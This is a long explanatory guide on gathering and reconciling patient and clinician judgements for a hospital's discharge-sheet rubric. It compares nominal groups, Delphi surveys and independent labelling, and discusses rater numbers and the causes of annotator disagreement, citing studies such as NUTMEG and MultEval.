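In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written an answer or what the other evaluators thought of it. In the first two rounds, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria and explained their scores. In the third, they marked errors yes or no and described them. Two analysts assessed the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments.

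In the third round, the evaluators gave the same verdict on an answer about whether any law bans AI in public schools, but for different reasons. One thought the answer was out of date, another thought it was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic. Kappa would count this as perfect agreement. In the second round, two evaluators made nearly the same complaint about an answer on a travel schedule, that it gave no actual timetable, but one gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other gave it the middle score. The third gave it full marks without comment.

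The hospital's two panels may also have had different reasons for rejecting the same 20 sheets. Patients may have rejected a two-page sheet because it left out some side effects, while clinicians may have rejected it because it was a page too long. No revision of that sheet would satisfy both panels, yet it appears in the table as agreement.

Oliveira and colleagues also found that the evaluators mixed up the criteria. For example, they marked answers down for correctness when their comments were about depth or bias, and they confused relevance with consistency. They effectively reduced the list to a few general impressions of whether an answer was complete, clear and natural. This continued in the second round, when they saw only the questions and not the names of the criteria. The evaluators also tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor.

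The study had only three evaluators, all academics in communication and technology, and the paper gives examples without counting how often each kind of confusion occurred. The analysts also decided what counted as confusion by comparing the comments with their own definitions. Someone who marks an incomplete answer down for correctness may believe that an answer can't be correct if it leaves out something important. An organiser who wants to know what people mean by a word would count that as a finding, even though the analysts counted it as confusion.

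These results are still a good reason not to start with a long form. The hospital can ask for one overall verdict and a reason, then work out the criteria from the reasons. If it does want separate scores for qualities such as completeness and clarity, it should include one sheet that is complete but unclear and another that is clear but incomplete. People who give each sheet similar scores for completeness and clarity probably aren't judging the two separately.

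### How many people and how many outputs

Evaluation teams commonly use one to five raters per output. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that this is often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. If a team only wants the majority verdict, adding outputs usually helps more than adding raters. They base this on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), which simulated different ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings. For every dataset it tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

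A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that those numbers are optimistic. It accounts for each rater bringing the same habits to the many items they judge. For a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, 1,000 ratings were still enough on two measures, but only with 100 raters per conversation, up from 40. For a set of social media comments, the total number of ratings needed rose two- to fivefold.

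All these simulations tested whether the ratings could show that one model was better than another, so they offer only an indirect guide for finding out what people want. For that purpose, the hospital can use the ordinary margin of error for a survey. If half of a group accepts a sheet and n members of the group have judged it, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The margin of error is 44 percentage points with five people, 22 with 20 and 10 with 100, assuming that they are a random sample. Twenty patients and 20 clinicians would reveal a gap between the groups as large as 90% against 20%, but not one as small as 60% against 45%. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item, and cite a project in which 641 people labelled 15 examples.

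If 20 patients and 20 clinicians each rated every sheet, 1,000 ratings would cover 25 sheets. Five repeated sheets would bring each person's total to 30, best split over two sittings because tired people make more mistakes. The hospital could instead spread the 1,000 ratings over 100 sheets, with each person judging 25. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, and the overall agreement figure would be based on a wider range of sheets. But only five patients and five clinicians would see each sheet, too few to show whether the groups really disagree about it. To find out what divides people, the hospital should have everyone rate the same 25 sheets.

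## How the methods compare when tested against each other

Since the 1960s, researchers have given the same task to nominal groups, Delphi groups, ordinary discussion groups and people working alone. They mostly measured how many ideas people produced, how satisfied people were, or how close the answers came to a known truth. The hospital wants to know which method best shows where patients and clinicians disagree, and these experiments only partly answer that.

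### Ideas, satisfaction and cost

The experiment most like the hospital's situation took place at a large university in the American Midwest. Van de Ven and Delbecq, who invented the nominal group technique, published it in 1974, and *An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique* (Stephenson, 1978) describes it in detail. Sixty groups of seven had to define the job of a dormitory counsellor, a task with no known right answer. Each group consisted of two student affairs staff, a counsellor, two student residents and two dormitory officers. Twenty groups used the nominal group technique, 20 answered two Delphi questionnaires and 20 held an ordinary discussion.

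The nominal and Delphi groups came up with similar numbers of ideas, and both produced more than the discussion groups. Nominal group members were the most satisfied. People in the discussion groups complained of pressure to conform, while Delphi participants said that anonymity freed them from it.

Van de Ven also recorded the time each method took. The third row below adds the staff's hours to those of the seven participants:

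| | Ordinary discussion | Nominal group | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per group | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Hours per participant | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total hours per group | 13.0 | 14.9 | 10.6 |
| Calendar time | Four evenings | Four evenings | Five months |

Delphi took the most staff time but the least time overall, which matters if the participants are busy clinicians. Online questionnaires would shorten the five months considerably.

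Other experiments cast doubt on the nominal group's advantage in producing ideas. Stephenson describes a 1975 study by Green in which 14 groups of five students listed problems with a computing course. Nominal and ordinary groups listed about the same number, although Green left out the discussion step and the students already knew the problems well. In a 1969 experiment by Rotter and Portugal, students who worked alone throughout found more solutions than those who spent half the time in a group, and groups that worked together throughout found the fewest. Private writing may therefore account for much of what the nominal group technique achieves.

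Counting ideas is also a poor way to measure disagreement. A group that listed ten criteria everyone accepts would score higher than one that listed five and discovered the dispute over side effects.

### Accuracy

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check which method gets closest to it. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided ten graduate students into two groups of five and gave them 20 almanac-style questions. Each group answered half the questions by discussion and half by Delphi's anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. A coin tossed 20 times would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for Delphi.

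In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw a summary of everyone's answers and answered again. They then discussed the questions in small groups and answered a third time. Seeing the summary improved the group's answer on eight questions and worsened it on four, while discussion improved nine and worsened eight. Discussion always came after the summary, so it may have had less left to improve.

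Gustafson and colleagues got a different result in 1973, when they asked students to judge how likely a person of a given height was to be male or female. Nominal groups were the most accurate and Delphi groups the least. But *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) describes two follow-up studies that found small differences or almost none. One of the researchers, Fischer, suggested that the scoring explained much of the contrast. Gustafson's team scored odds, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are close. For example, odds of 20 to 1 and 50 to 1 are probabilities of 95% and 98%.

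Each of these early results favoured a method that one of the researchers had helped to invent. Dalkey helped develop Delphi, and Delbecq worked on both the dormitory study and Gustafson's. This makes the later tests more important, though it doesn't show that the researchers were biased.

Seaver tested five conditions, from no interaction to discussion until everyone agreed, on ten groups of four people. A simple average of the estimates people had made alone generally worked as well as any form of interaction. Interaction made the estimates more extreme and less well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities were further from how often people were right.

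*A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) describes a larger experiment with 324 undergraduates. It compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 people on four questions. Two asked how many of 100 people of a given weight or height would be men, and the others asked for the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound.

Everyone answered each question three times. Between trials, members of the nominal groups presented their estimates and reasons aloud and discussed them briefly. Members of the Delphi groups sat behind partitions and read one another's estimates and reasons on paper. The remaining students reconsidered their estimates alone, and the researchers put them into groups at random only afterwards. In every condition, the group's answer was the average of its members' estimates.

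The table shows the average answers for Jupiter, whose diameter the researchers gave as 86,800 miles, and people's confidence across all four questions on a seven-point scale:

| | Jupiter, first trial | Jupiter, third trial | Confidence, first trial | Confidence, third trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal groups | 154,000 | 198,600 | 3.07 | 3.79 |
| Delphi groups | 95,990 | 173,100 | 3.52 | 4.21 |
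| People working alone | 119,600 | 136,600 | 3.05 | 3.46 |

Jupiter is the most striking case, and the Delphi groups did move closer to the truth on the weight question. But across all four questions, neither technique reliably improved with repetition, even though people became more confident. The nominal groups were significantly less accurate than both the Delphi groups and the averages of people working alone. Those averages were slightly more accurate than the Delphi groups' answers, but chance could explain that difference.

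Students in the nominal groups still gave their method the best ratings, so anyone choosing by satisfaction survey would have chosen the least accurate method. Boje and Murnighan also noticed students in both kinds of group trying to influence others by claiming relevant expertise, such as having taken an astronomy course. A consultant at the hospital's meeting has expertise on which side effects are dangerous, but not on how many a patient wants to read about.

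The experiment showed no effect of group size on accuracy, but it could easily have missed one. It had at most seven groups for each combination of method and size, as Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*.

A systematic review of Delphi experiments is more favourable to the method. Delphi was more accurate than the combined answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. According to the review, laboratory versions often differ from Delphi as its designers intended, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive.

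Bolger and colleagues ask when a change of opinion makes a judgement better. This requires people with less accurate answers to move towards those with more accurate ones more often than the reverse. In their experiment, 252 people each made ten yes-or-no forecasts. For each forecast, they read between six and 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of which contradicted their own. The researchers then calculated:

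net gain = changes from wrong to right − changes from right to wrong

People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes for better and worse roughly cancelled out. On one question, far more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so an argument that changes people's minds is not necessarily a good one.

The hospital could use this formula to test whether a meeting improves people's knowledge of how common a side effect is, but not for questions of value, which have no correct answer.

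### Whether disagreements about values survive

None of these comparisons measured how much disagreement about values remained after each method. The dormitory experiment had suitable participants, since staff and residents may well want different things from a counsellor. The researchers could have asked everyone privately what the job should involve, then checked which differences appeared in each group's final description. Instead, they counted ideas and measured satisfaction. *A comparison of two group-process techniques* (Salasin, Bregman and colleagues, 1981) likewise compared a Delphi survey with a nominal group meeting by number of ideas, amount of information, cost and participants' satisfaction.

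Some studies count agreement itself as success. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* tested three processes on nine planning teams of research and marketing staff. Combining a nominal process with discussion produced very high agreement and a strong team spirit. The nominal process alone produced agreement without much team spirit, and discussion alone produced neither. By this measure, a process that left a disagreement visible would have scored badly even if the marketing staff had a good reason to want something different from the research staff.

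*Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments* (Dalkey and Rourke, 1971) tested Delphi on values. Two groups of students listed and rated what mattered in higher education and for quality of life. After feedback, the spread of ratings shrank about as much as it did for factual questions, and the researchers concluded that Delphi was suitable for both.

An organiser looking for disagreement should see the same result as a warning. Dalkey proposed in 1969 that value judgements with any substance should converge after feedback and should not form a U shape, with most ratings at the two ends of the scale. But if patients rate the full list of side effects near 9 and clinicians rate it near 1, the ratings form that shape. By his test, their disagreement would count against the judgements, even if everyone had thought carefully.

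Dalkey also mentioned some evidence that people converge very little when they say how they personally feel. Perhaps the students treated "What matters in higher education?" as a question with a shared answer, unlike "Would you accept this sheet?" Nobody has tested that explanation here, but it is another reason to ask people for their own views.

*Achieving Organizational Consensus with Respect to R&D Project Selection Criteria* is closer to the hospital's task because four organisations used its method to set criteria. Staff repeatedly compared options in pairs and discussed the results. Two organisations reached high agreement, while the other two lacked a strong leader and a clear common purpose. The study concluded that the method may be useful for "disclosing hidden value conflicts". It didn't compare the method with another, so it can't show which of the two would disclose more conflicts.

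Bolger and colleagues suggest that consensus may be the best outcome when there is no right answer. That makes sense if one decision has to apply to everybody. But the hospital could give different patients different sheets, and it won't consider that if the method has already removed the disagreement.

A future experiment could measure what survives by collecting private ratings first, assigning people to methods at random and calculating:

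share surviving = gap between the groups at the end ÷ gap between them at the start

Suppose 90% of patients and 20% of clinicians initially want the full list, and 75% of patients and 40% of clinicians want it afterwards. The gap has fallen from 70 percentage points to 35, so half of it remains. The experimenters would also need to ask people why they changed their answers, and collect their ratings again in private a few weeks later.

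### The three methods side by side

None of the experiments had people label finished outputs independently. The closest were Boje and Murnighan's and Seaver's, in which some people worked alone, but they were estimating quantities and probabilities. The evidence on labelling in the table below comes from the studies of labelling and criteria drift described earlier.

Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the final vote in the nominal group technique. If a consultant sighs at an item such as "full list of side effects", that item may therefore receive fewer points, even though everyone votes in private.

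In the table, (E) marks entries that rest on evidence and (R) marks those that rest on reasoning.

| | Nominal group technique | Delphi survey | Independent labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it brings out | More ideas than ordinary discussion in some experiments (E); what people mean, because others can ask (R) | About as many ideas as a nominal group (E); how common each view is in a large group (R) | Different readings of the same criterion (E); standards people apply without stating them (R) |
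| What it can suppress | Priorities that lose points after a negative remark (E); views people won't read aloud (R) | Differences that shrink after feedback (E); criteria that miss the consensus threshold (E) | Personal views, if a detailed guide replaces them (E); anything the chosen outputs don't show (R) |
| Cost | 4.4 staff hours for a group of seven, plus 1.5 hours per participant (E) | 7.1 staff hours for a group of seven, plus half an hour per participant (E) | About two hours per participant for 30 outputs, at four minutes each (R) |
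| Time | One meeting per group (E) | Five months in the dormitory experiment (E); probably weeks online (R) | A few days once the outputs are ready (R) |
| Best use | Collecting and clarifying criteria in a small group (R) | Surveying many people, or people who can't meet (R) | Checking whether people who accept the same wording judge outputs alike (R) |

### Which order to use them in

None of the experiments covered here tested all three methods in sequence, so the following recommendations rest on reasoning. The main principle is to collect private answers before people can influence one another. People can still join a meeting or a Delphi survey after labelling outputs alone, but they can no longer give an independent judgment once they have seen the group's views.

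Suppose that a single ward is building the discharge assistant and can ask three patients and three clinicians. A short sequence would be enough:

1. Everyone reads the prompt and spends ten minutes writing criteria alone.
2. Everyone labels the same 15 sheets alone, giving a verdict and a reason for each. At four minutes a sheet, this takes an hour.
3. The six people hold a 90-minute nominal group meeting. They spend most of the discussion on the sheets and criteria that divided them, then vote privately.

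This takes each person less than three hours. A Delphi survey would add little, because six people who know each other could probably guess who wrote what.

If a national health service planned to offer the assistant in every hospital, it would need to hear from many more people:

1. Patients, clinicians, relatives and ward staff hold separate nominal group meetings in several places to collect criteria.
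2. At least 20 people from each group label the same 25 sheets. The organiser looks for criteria that people accept in words but apply differently, and splits or rewords them.
3. A few hundred people rate the reworded criteria in a Delphi survey. The organiser keeps each group's first-round ratings.

Labelling comes before the survey here because, if a criterion is vaguely worded, hundreds of ratings might give the health service only a precise measure of a false agreement. If money runs short, the organiser should cut the later Delphi rounds first. A single round shows how many people in each group hold each view, though not whether they would change their minds after hearing the other side's reasons.

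## Telling real disagreement from error and misunderstanding

By this stage, the hospital has a list of sheets and criteria on which patients and clinicians differ. Some differences will be noise from slips, inattention or unclear instructions. Others will be systematic, meaning they persist when people judge carefully and understand the task the same way. The hospital needs to tell the two apart before deciding what goes in the rubric. Otherwise, it might spend a meeting arguing over a sentence somebody misread, or dismiss the patients' view as a mistake.

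### How researchers stopped treating all disagreement as error

People who built datasets for language software long assumed that each item had one correct label and that anyone who disagreed with the majority was wrong. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how often each rater makes errors, but it still assumes one correct label. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens point out in *NUTMEG* (2025) that such methods treat any departure from the consensus as a mistake, which makes a group with a different view look incompetent.

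*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) summarises the work that challenged this assumption. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects an ambiguous item rather than a careless rater. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that splits persisted as they collected more ratings. If a 3–2 split came only from occasional slips, a hundred raters should produce a large majority, so a split that stays near 60–40 needs another explanation. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" in 2022, partly because "disagreement" and "noise" suggest that something has gone wrong.

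According to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Basile and colleagues named three causes of disagreement in 2021: the annotator's opinions, the difficulty of the data, and changes in a person's state of mind over time. Uma and colleagues added errors and imprecise instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes under data, task and annotators, and notes that they can interact. For example, patients and clinicians may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that they have different values.

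Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted the causes of disagreement about chatbot answers. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators helped them release the individual ratings. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements. These were the main causes, and one pair could have several:

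| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Most of the other causes concerned whether and how the chatbot should refuse a request. In one typical dispute over length, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

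Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible because length is prominent among the causes they list, but the list has no category for careless clicks. Its "Errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answer, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but not minded. The researchers also inferred the causes themselves, and people looking for a sensible reason behind a choice can usually find one. A team that can still contact its raters can improve on this by testing each explanation.

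### Six causes and a test for each

The table gives a test for each of the main causes:

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A nurse accepts a sheet with the wrong dose | Show the same sheet again, days later | The nurse changes the verdict |
| Unclear wording in a criterion | "Explains the side effects" means all of them to one person and the dangerous ones to another | Reword the criterion and ask again | People now agree on which sheets satisfy it |
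| Missing information | A patient doesn't know that the box contains a full leaflet | Tell everyone | Verdicts move closer together |
| An ambiguous output | A sheet says "Take two tablets daily", which could mean together or apart | Correct the sentence and ask again | The dispute disappears |
| Different goals | A patient wants to recognise every effect, while a clinician wants the patient to keep taking the tablets | Ask for reasons, including what the sheet is for | People name different purposes |
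| Different values | People disagree about how much worry a fuller list is worth | Split the ratings by group, then offer a choice between the two things at stake | The choices still differ when people agree on the facts |

The organiser should change only one thing at a time. People change some verdicts just because they are asked twice, so it helps to give a new fact to half of each group and have the other half judge again without it. If verdicts shift equally in both halves, the fact made no difference.

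Asking annotators to label the same item twice shows how much of their disagreement could come from careless mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited three native speakers for each of three Arabic dialects to label YouTube comments as sexist or not. They repeated 96 comments in later batches, and annotators gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average. Annotators also correctly labeled 98.3% of the clear-cut items included as checks. Yet the three annotators for a dialect split two to one on 34.1% of the comments.

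In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagree. This makes it possible to compare disagreement between people with changes of mind:

disagreement between two people = 34.1% × 2/3 = 22.7%

changes in one person's own label = 100% − 93.4% = 6.6%

Slips alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large, although 96 repeats are a small sample and some annotators may have remembered their first answer. A better explanation is that annotators had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Two annotators in the Moroccan group judged the same comments with the same guidelines, but one labelled 33.2% of them sexist and the other labelled 55.3%.

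Experts can be much less consistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether chatbot answers satisfied HealthBench criteria. Most cases had two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately agreed on whether anything was uncertain, and why. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

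This suggests that filling gaps in a scenario may reduce disagreement. If the hospital doesn't say whether the man on lisinopril lives alone or has taken the drug before, each rater has to imagine a patient. But the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria also explained little, and excluding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from slips. The hospital's repeated sheets would let it estimate that.

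### Testing the dispute over side effects

Suppose that 20 patients and 20 clinicians choose between the long and short sheets for the man taking lisinopril. The organiser then runs the tests in turn, with these invented results:

| Stage | Patients who prefer the long sheet | Clinicians who prefer the long sheet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 70 points |
| Same sheets a week later | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 65 points |
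| After rewording the criterion | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 65 points |
| After editing the long sheet | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 60 points |
| After sharing missing facts | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 30 points |

Hardly anyone changes their mind after a week, so slips don't explain the disagreement. The organiser then replaces "explains the side effects the patient needs to know about" with two criteria, "lists every known side effect" and "lists only the dangerous side effects". Everyone now agrees on which sheet satisfies which criterion, but they still want different sheets, so the vague wording hid their disagreement but didn't cause it.

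One clinician had rejected the long sheet because the minor effects came straight after the advice to call the ward, so patients might think they should call about a headache. Putting the minor effects under their own heading deals with that objection.

Learning the missing facts makes the biggest difference. After a pharmacist explains that every box contains the manufacturer's leaflet, four patients decide they don't need the list twice. Two clinicians decide the longer list would save time when a ward nurse reports that patients often phone about a cough they can't find on the sheet.

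Reasons matter most for the remaining 30-point gap. Eight of the 13 patients might say that they want to recognise a minor effect without phoning anyone. A sheet listing a few common effects might meet that goal. The other five might say that it isn't for the hospital to decide what they know about their own treatment. To test whether this is a value judgement, the organiser could ask, "Would you still want everyone to get the full list if it led one patient in 50 to stop taking the tablets?" Someone who says yes is making a value judgement, which no leaflet will change. The organiser should also ask the clinicians whether they would still object if the full list carried no such risk. Those who would drop their objection are worried about the consequences, and evidence about how patients react to the list could settle the matter for them.

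With only 20 people in a group, the small changes mean little. The organiser should also check whether another difference between people, such as a past bad reaction to a medicine, explains the remaining split better than whether they are patients.

### Which disputes discussion can resolve

The pharmacist could correct a misunderstanding because somebody had noticed it. Often, people only discover what others don't know by talking to them. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when such conversations work in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The second task came with written definitions, and 25 of its 40 sentences had known answers.

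Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, although some groups later lost a member. The groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds of anonymous text chat. Afterwards, each worker privately chose a label or marked the case "irresolvable", and selected possible causes of the dispute from a list. A case counted as resolved only if everybody in the group chose the same label.

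Across 308 group discussions, groups were less likely to resolve a case when more members attributed the dispute to personal taste, differing definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups were more likely to be right when members mentioned missing context, and less likely when they thought the case needed more expertise. This broadly matches the tests above, since people can supply a fact in conversation more easily than they can change someone's preference.

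However, the workers named the causes after the discussion, so someone who failed to persuade the others may have concluded from that failure that the matter was subjective. The hospital can avoid this by asking people for the likely cause both before and after they talk.

Discussion did improve accuracy on the sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their labels showed no detectable improvement, even when they could see that others disagreed, but these comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. In *Cicero* (2019), extended real-time discussion raised accuracy on a similar task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems with more limited exchanges. Both results concern questions with a correct answer, so they support discussing whether lisinopril can cause a cough, but not whether the sheet should mention it.

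In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups split two to one were about as likely to end up with the majority's label as not. Groups whose members all wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right. This may be because one well-informed person did most of the explaining in the successful groups. In a discussion of values, the same pattern could mean that a consultant talked until the patients gave up, so the hospital should collect final verdicts in private, as the researchers did.

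The annotation tool in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) scores each item separately for ambiguity and disagreement. The team collects more context for ambiguous items, while people discuss the disputed ones and write a guideline for similar cases. The hospital could sort its sheets the same way, but it should wait to write guidelines until it has decided how to handle the disputes.

### How NUTMEG separates careless labels from group differences

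Talking through every disputed item is impractical when thousands of people have labelled a dataset. Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG, a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discount careless labels while keeping differences between groups. For the hospital's sheets, it would work like this:

1. The organiser supplies every individual label and records whether each rater is a patient or a clinician.
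2. The model assumes that each group has one true label for each sheet. The patients' label may differ from the clinicians', and at the outset every possible label is equally likely.
3. The model gives each rater a competence, which is the chance that they are paying attention on any one sheet. An attentive rater always gives their group's label.
4. An inattentive rater chooses by habit, perhaps clicking "accept" most of the time. This can still produce the group's label by luck.
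5. The model searches for the combination of competences and habits that best explains all the labels, and works out how probable each group label is. Raters who often match their group count for more.

The chance that a rater gives a particular label is therefore:

chance = competence × (1 if it is the group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − competence) × (chance of choosing it by habit)

Suppose three patients label one sheet. Two with a competence of 0.2 accept it, and one with a competence of 0.9 rejects it. Assume all three choose at random when they aren't paying attention. If the patients' true label is "reject", the careful patient had a 0.95 chance of rejecting the sheet and the others each had a 0.4 chance of accepting it, so the probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If the true label is "accept", the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The model would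 therefore put the chance of "reject" at 0.152 ÷ (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, despite the two votes against it. The calculation doesn't use the clinicians' labels, so the clinicians can't outvote the patients.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one true label for everybody.

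In the simulation, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed and underestimated it when they almost always disagreed. It also needed enough raters from the smaller group. When that group made up 30% of the raters, NUTMEG identified its views with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. When the group made up 10%, NUTMEG was less accurate even with 15 labels per item. Recruiting more clinicians would therefore help the hospital more than recruiting more raters in general.

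The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, either giving their group's label or choosing at random. Real people don't always behave this way. Ivey and colleagues next used NUTMEG to prepare real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, then trained models on them to predict how different demographic groups would label new texts. For politeness, the predictions were closer to people's actual labels than those of models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. They think this is because disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow demographic lines. For example, some people objected to an encouraging remark that contained a swear word, and others didn't.

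The main danger for the hospital is that a patient who sincerely prefers short sheets would look careless, because NUTMEG allows each group only one true label and most patients prefer long sheets. The hospital should treat a low competence score as a reason to check that person's repeated sheets and written reasons. If both make sense, the person has a minority view and the hospital should keep their labels.

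Grouping raters by how they label can help when nobody has recorded their backgrounds or the obvious groups don't explain the split. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both had seen, then uses a standard clustering method to group similar raters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models trained on these clusters generally did better than models of the majority vote or of individual raters. But the researchers choose the number of clusters beforehand, so the method will divide people even if no real groups exist. They also scored the models against majority labels, which can't show that each cluster shares a point of view. The hospital would still need to ask the people in a cluster what they have in common.

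### Reducing noise before it reaches the data

Ivey and colleagues remove noise after people have labelled the items, whereas Kraus and Kroll try to prevent it. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and recommend deciding how subjective the task is before interpreting any disagreement. They describe three types of task, which all occur in the hospital's rubric:

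- **Observable content.** Whether a sheet fits on one page has a correct answer, so a disagreement is almost certainly a mistake.
- **Patterns that a guide can define.** Whether a sheet makes clear which symptoms are urgent leaves some room for reasonable disagreement, even with good instructions.
- **Personal judgement.** Whether a sheet tells the patient enough depends on people's experiences and beliefs, and no guide can define it fully without replacing their views.

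Kraus and Kroll advise teams to run a small pilot and ask, for each disagreement, whether the task design caused it, whether the labelling scheme was mistaken or ambiguous, and whether clearer instructions would remove it or people have to rely on personal judgement. But clearer instructions can almost always produce agreement, as they did among the researchers who classified violent television programmes, so the organiser should also ask whether people still hold their original opinions.

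Their own case study shows how easily an analysis can hide a difference of opinion. To choose between their two programs for filtering controversial questions, they asked people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but nobody answered the same question twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise. The researchers then scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3, and averaged the answers to each question. Most averages were close to "yes", so they recommended the stricter program. That was a reasonable basis for the choice, but an average can hide a split, as the point totals did in the hospital's vote.

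### Why naming the cause is unreliable

Even a careful team may not agree on why people disagree. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) present a tool that helps groups write criteria together and suggests a cause for each disagreement. They began by interviewing ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, four from industry and six from universities.

The interviewees described experts who joined late and had little say in the final criteria. One recalled that the developers "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Experts wanted to consult colleagues, but some wanted to think alone first. In one team, experts corrected bad chatbot answers and passed the before-and-after pairs to the developers, who had to guess the rule behind each correction. A wrong guess alone could cause a disagreement.

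Chiang and colleagues took five kinds of disagreement from consensus-building theory, which describes how groups move from a proposal to an agreement. In the hospital, they might look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | People understand "complete" differently |
| Mental model | People expect the LLM judge to apply "complete" in different ways |
| Information | Only the pharmacist knows about the leaflet in the box |
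| Goals | One person wants to inform patients and another wants to keep them on their tablets |
| Taste | People share those goals but give them different priority |

In MultEval, each person can privately test new wording for a criterion, see how it affects the judge's verdicts, and submit it with examples. Others comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The tool also suggests which of the five kinds of disagreement led to the proposal, and users can correct the suggestion.

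Four teaching experts from the University of Notre Dame tried the tool in a 90-minute session, writing criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors, based on 26 sample answers. Each expert spent ten minutes writing criteria alone. The group then had 30 minutes with the tool, but chose to spend the first ten comparing their lists and agreeing on vocabulary. They struggled to decide how specific the criteria should be and doubted whether small changes in wording would affect the judge. They also disagreed about the administrator's role. Some thought the administrator would decide which criteria to include, while the person who took the job saw it as "just a logistical administrative role".

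There were few other disputes, and the administrator accepted proposals without further review. The experts may have agreed easily because they knew each other and had similar training, which Chiang and colleagues describe as a best case. With so few disputes, the session barely tested the tool's ability to diagnose disagreement. Quick agreement may also have hidden some differences, since one expert said they would have argued harder for a criterion that came from personal experience.

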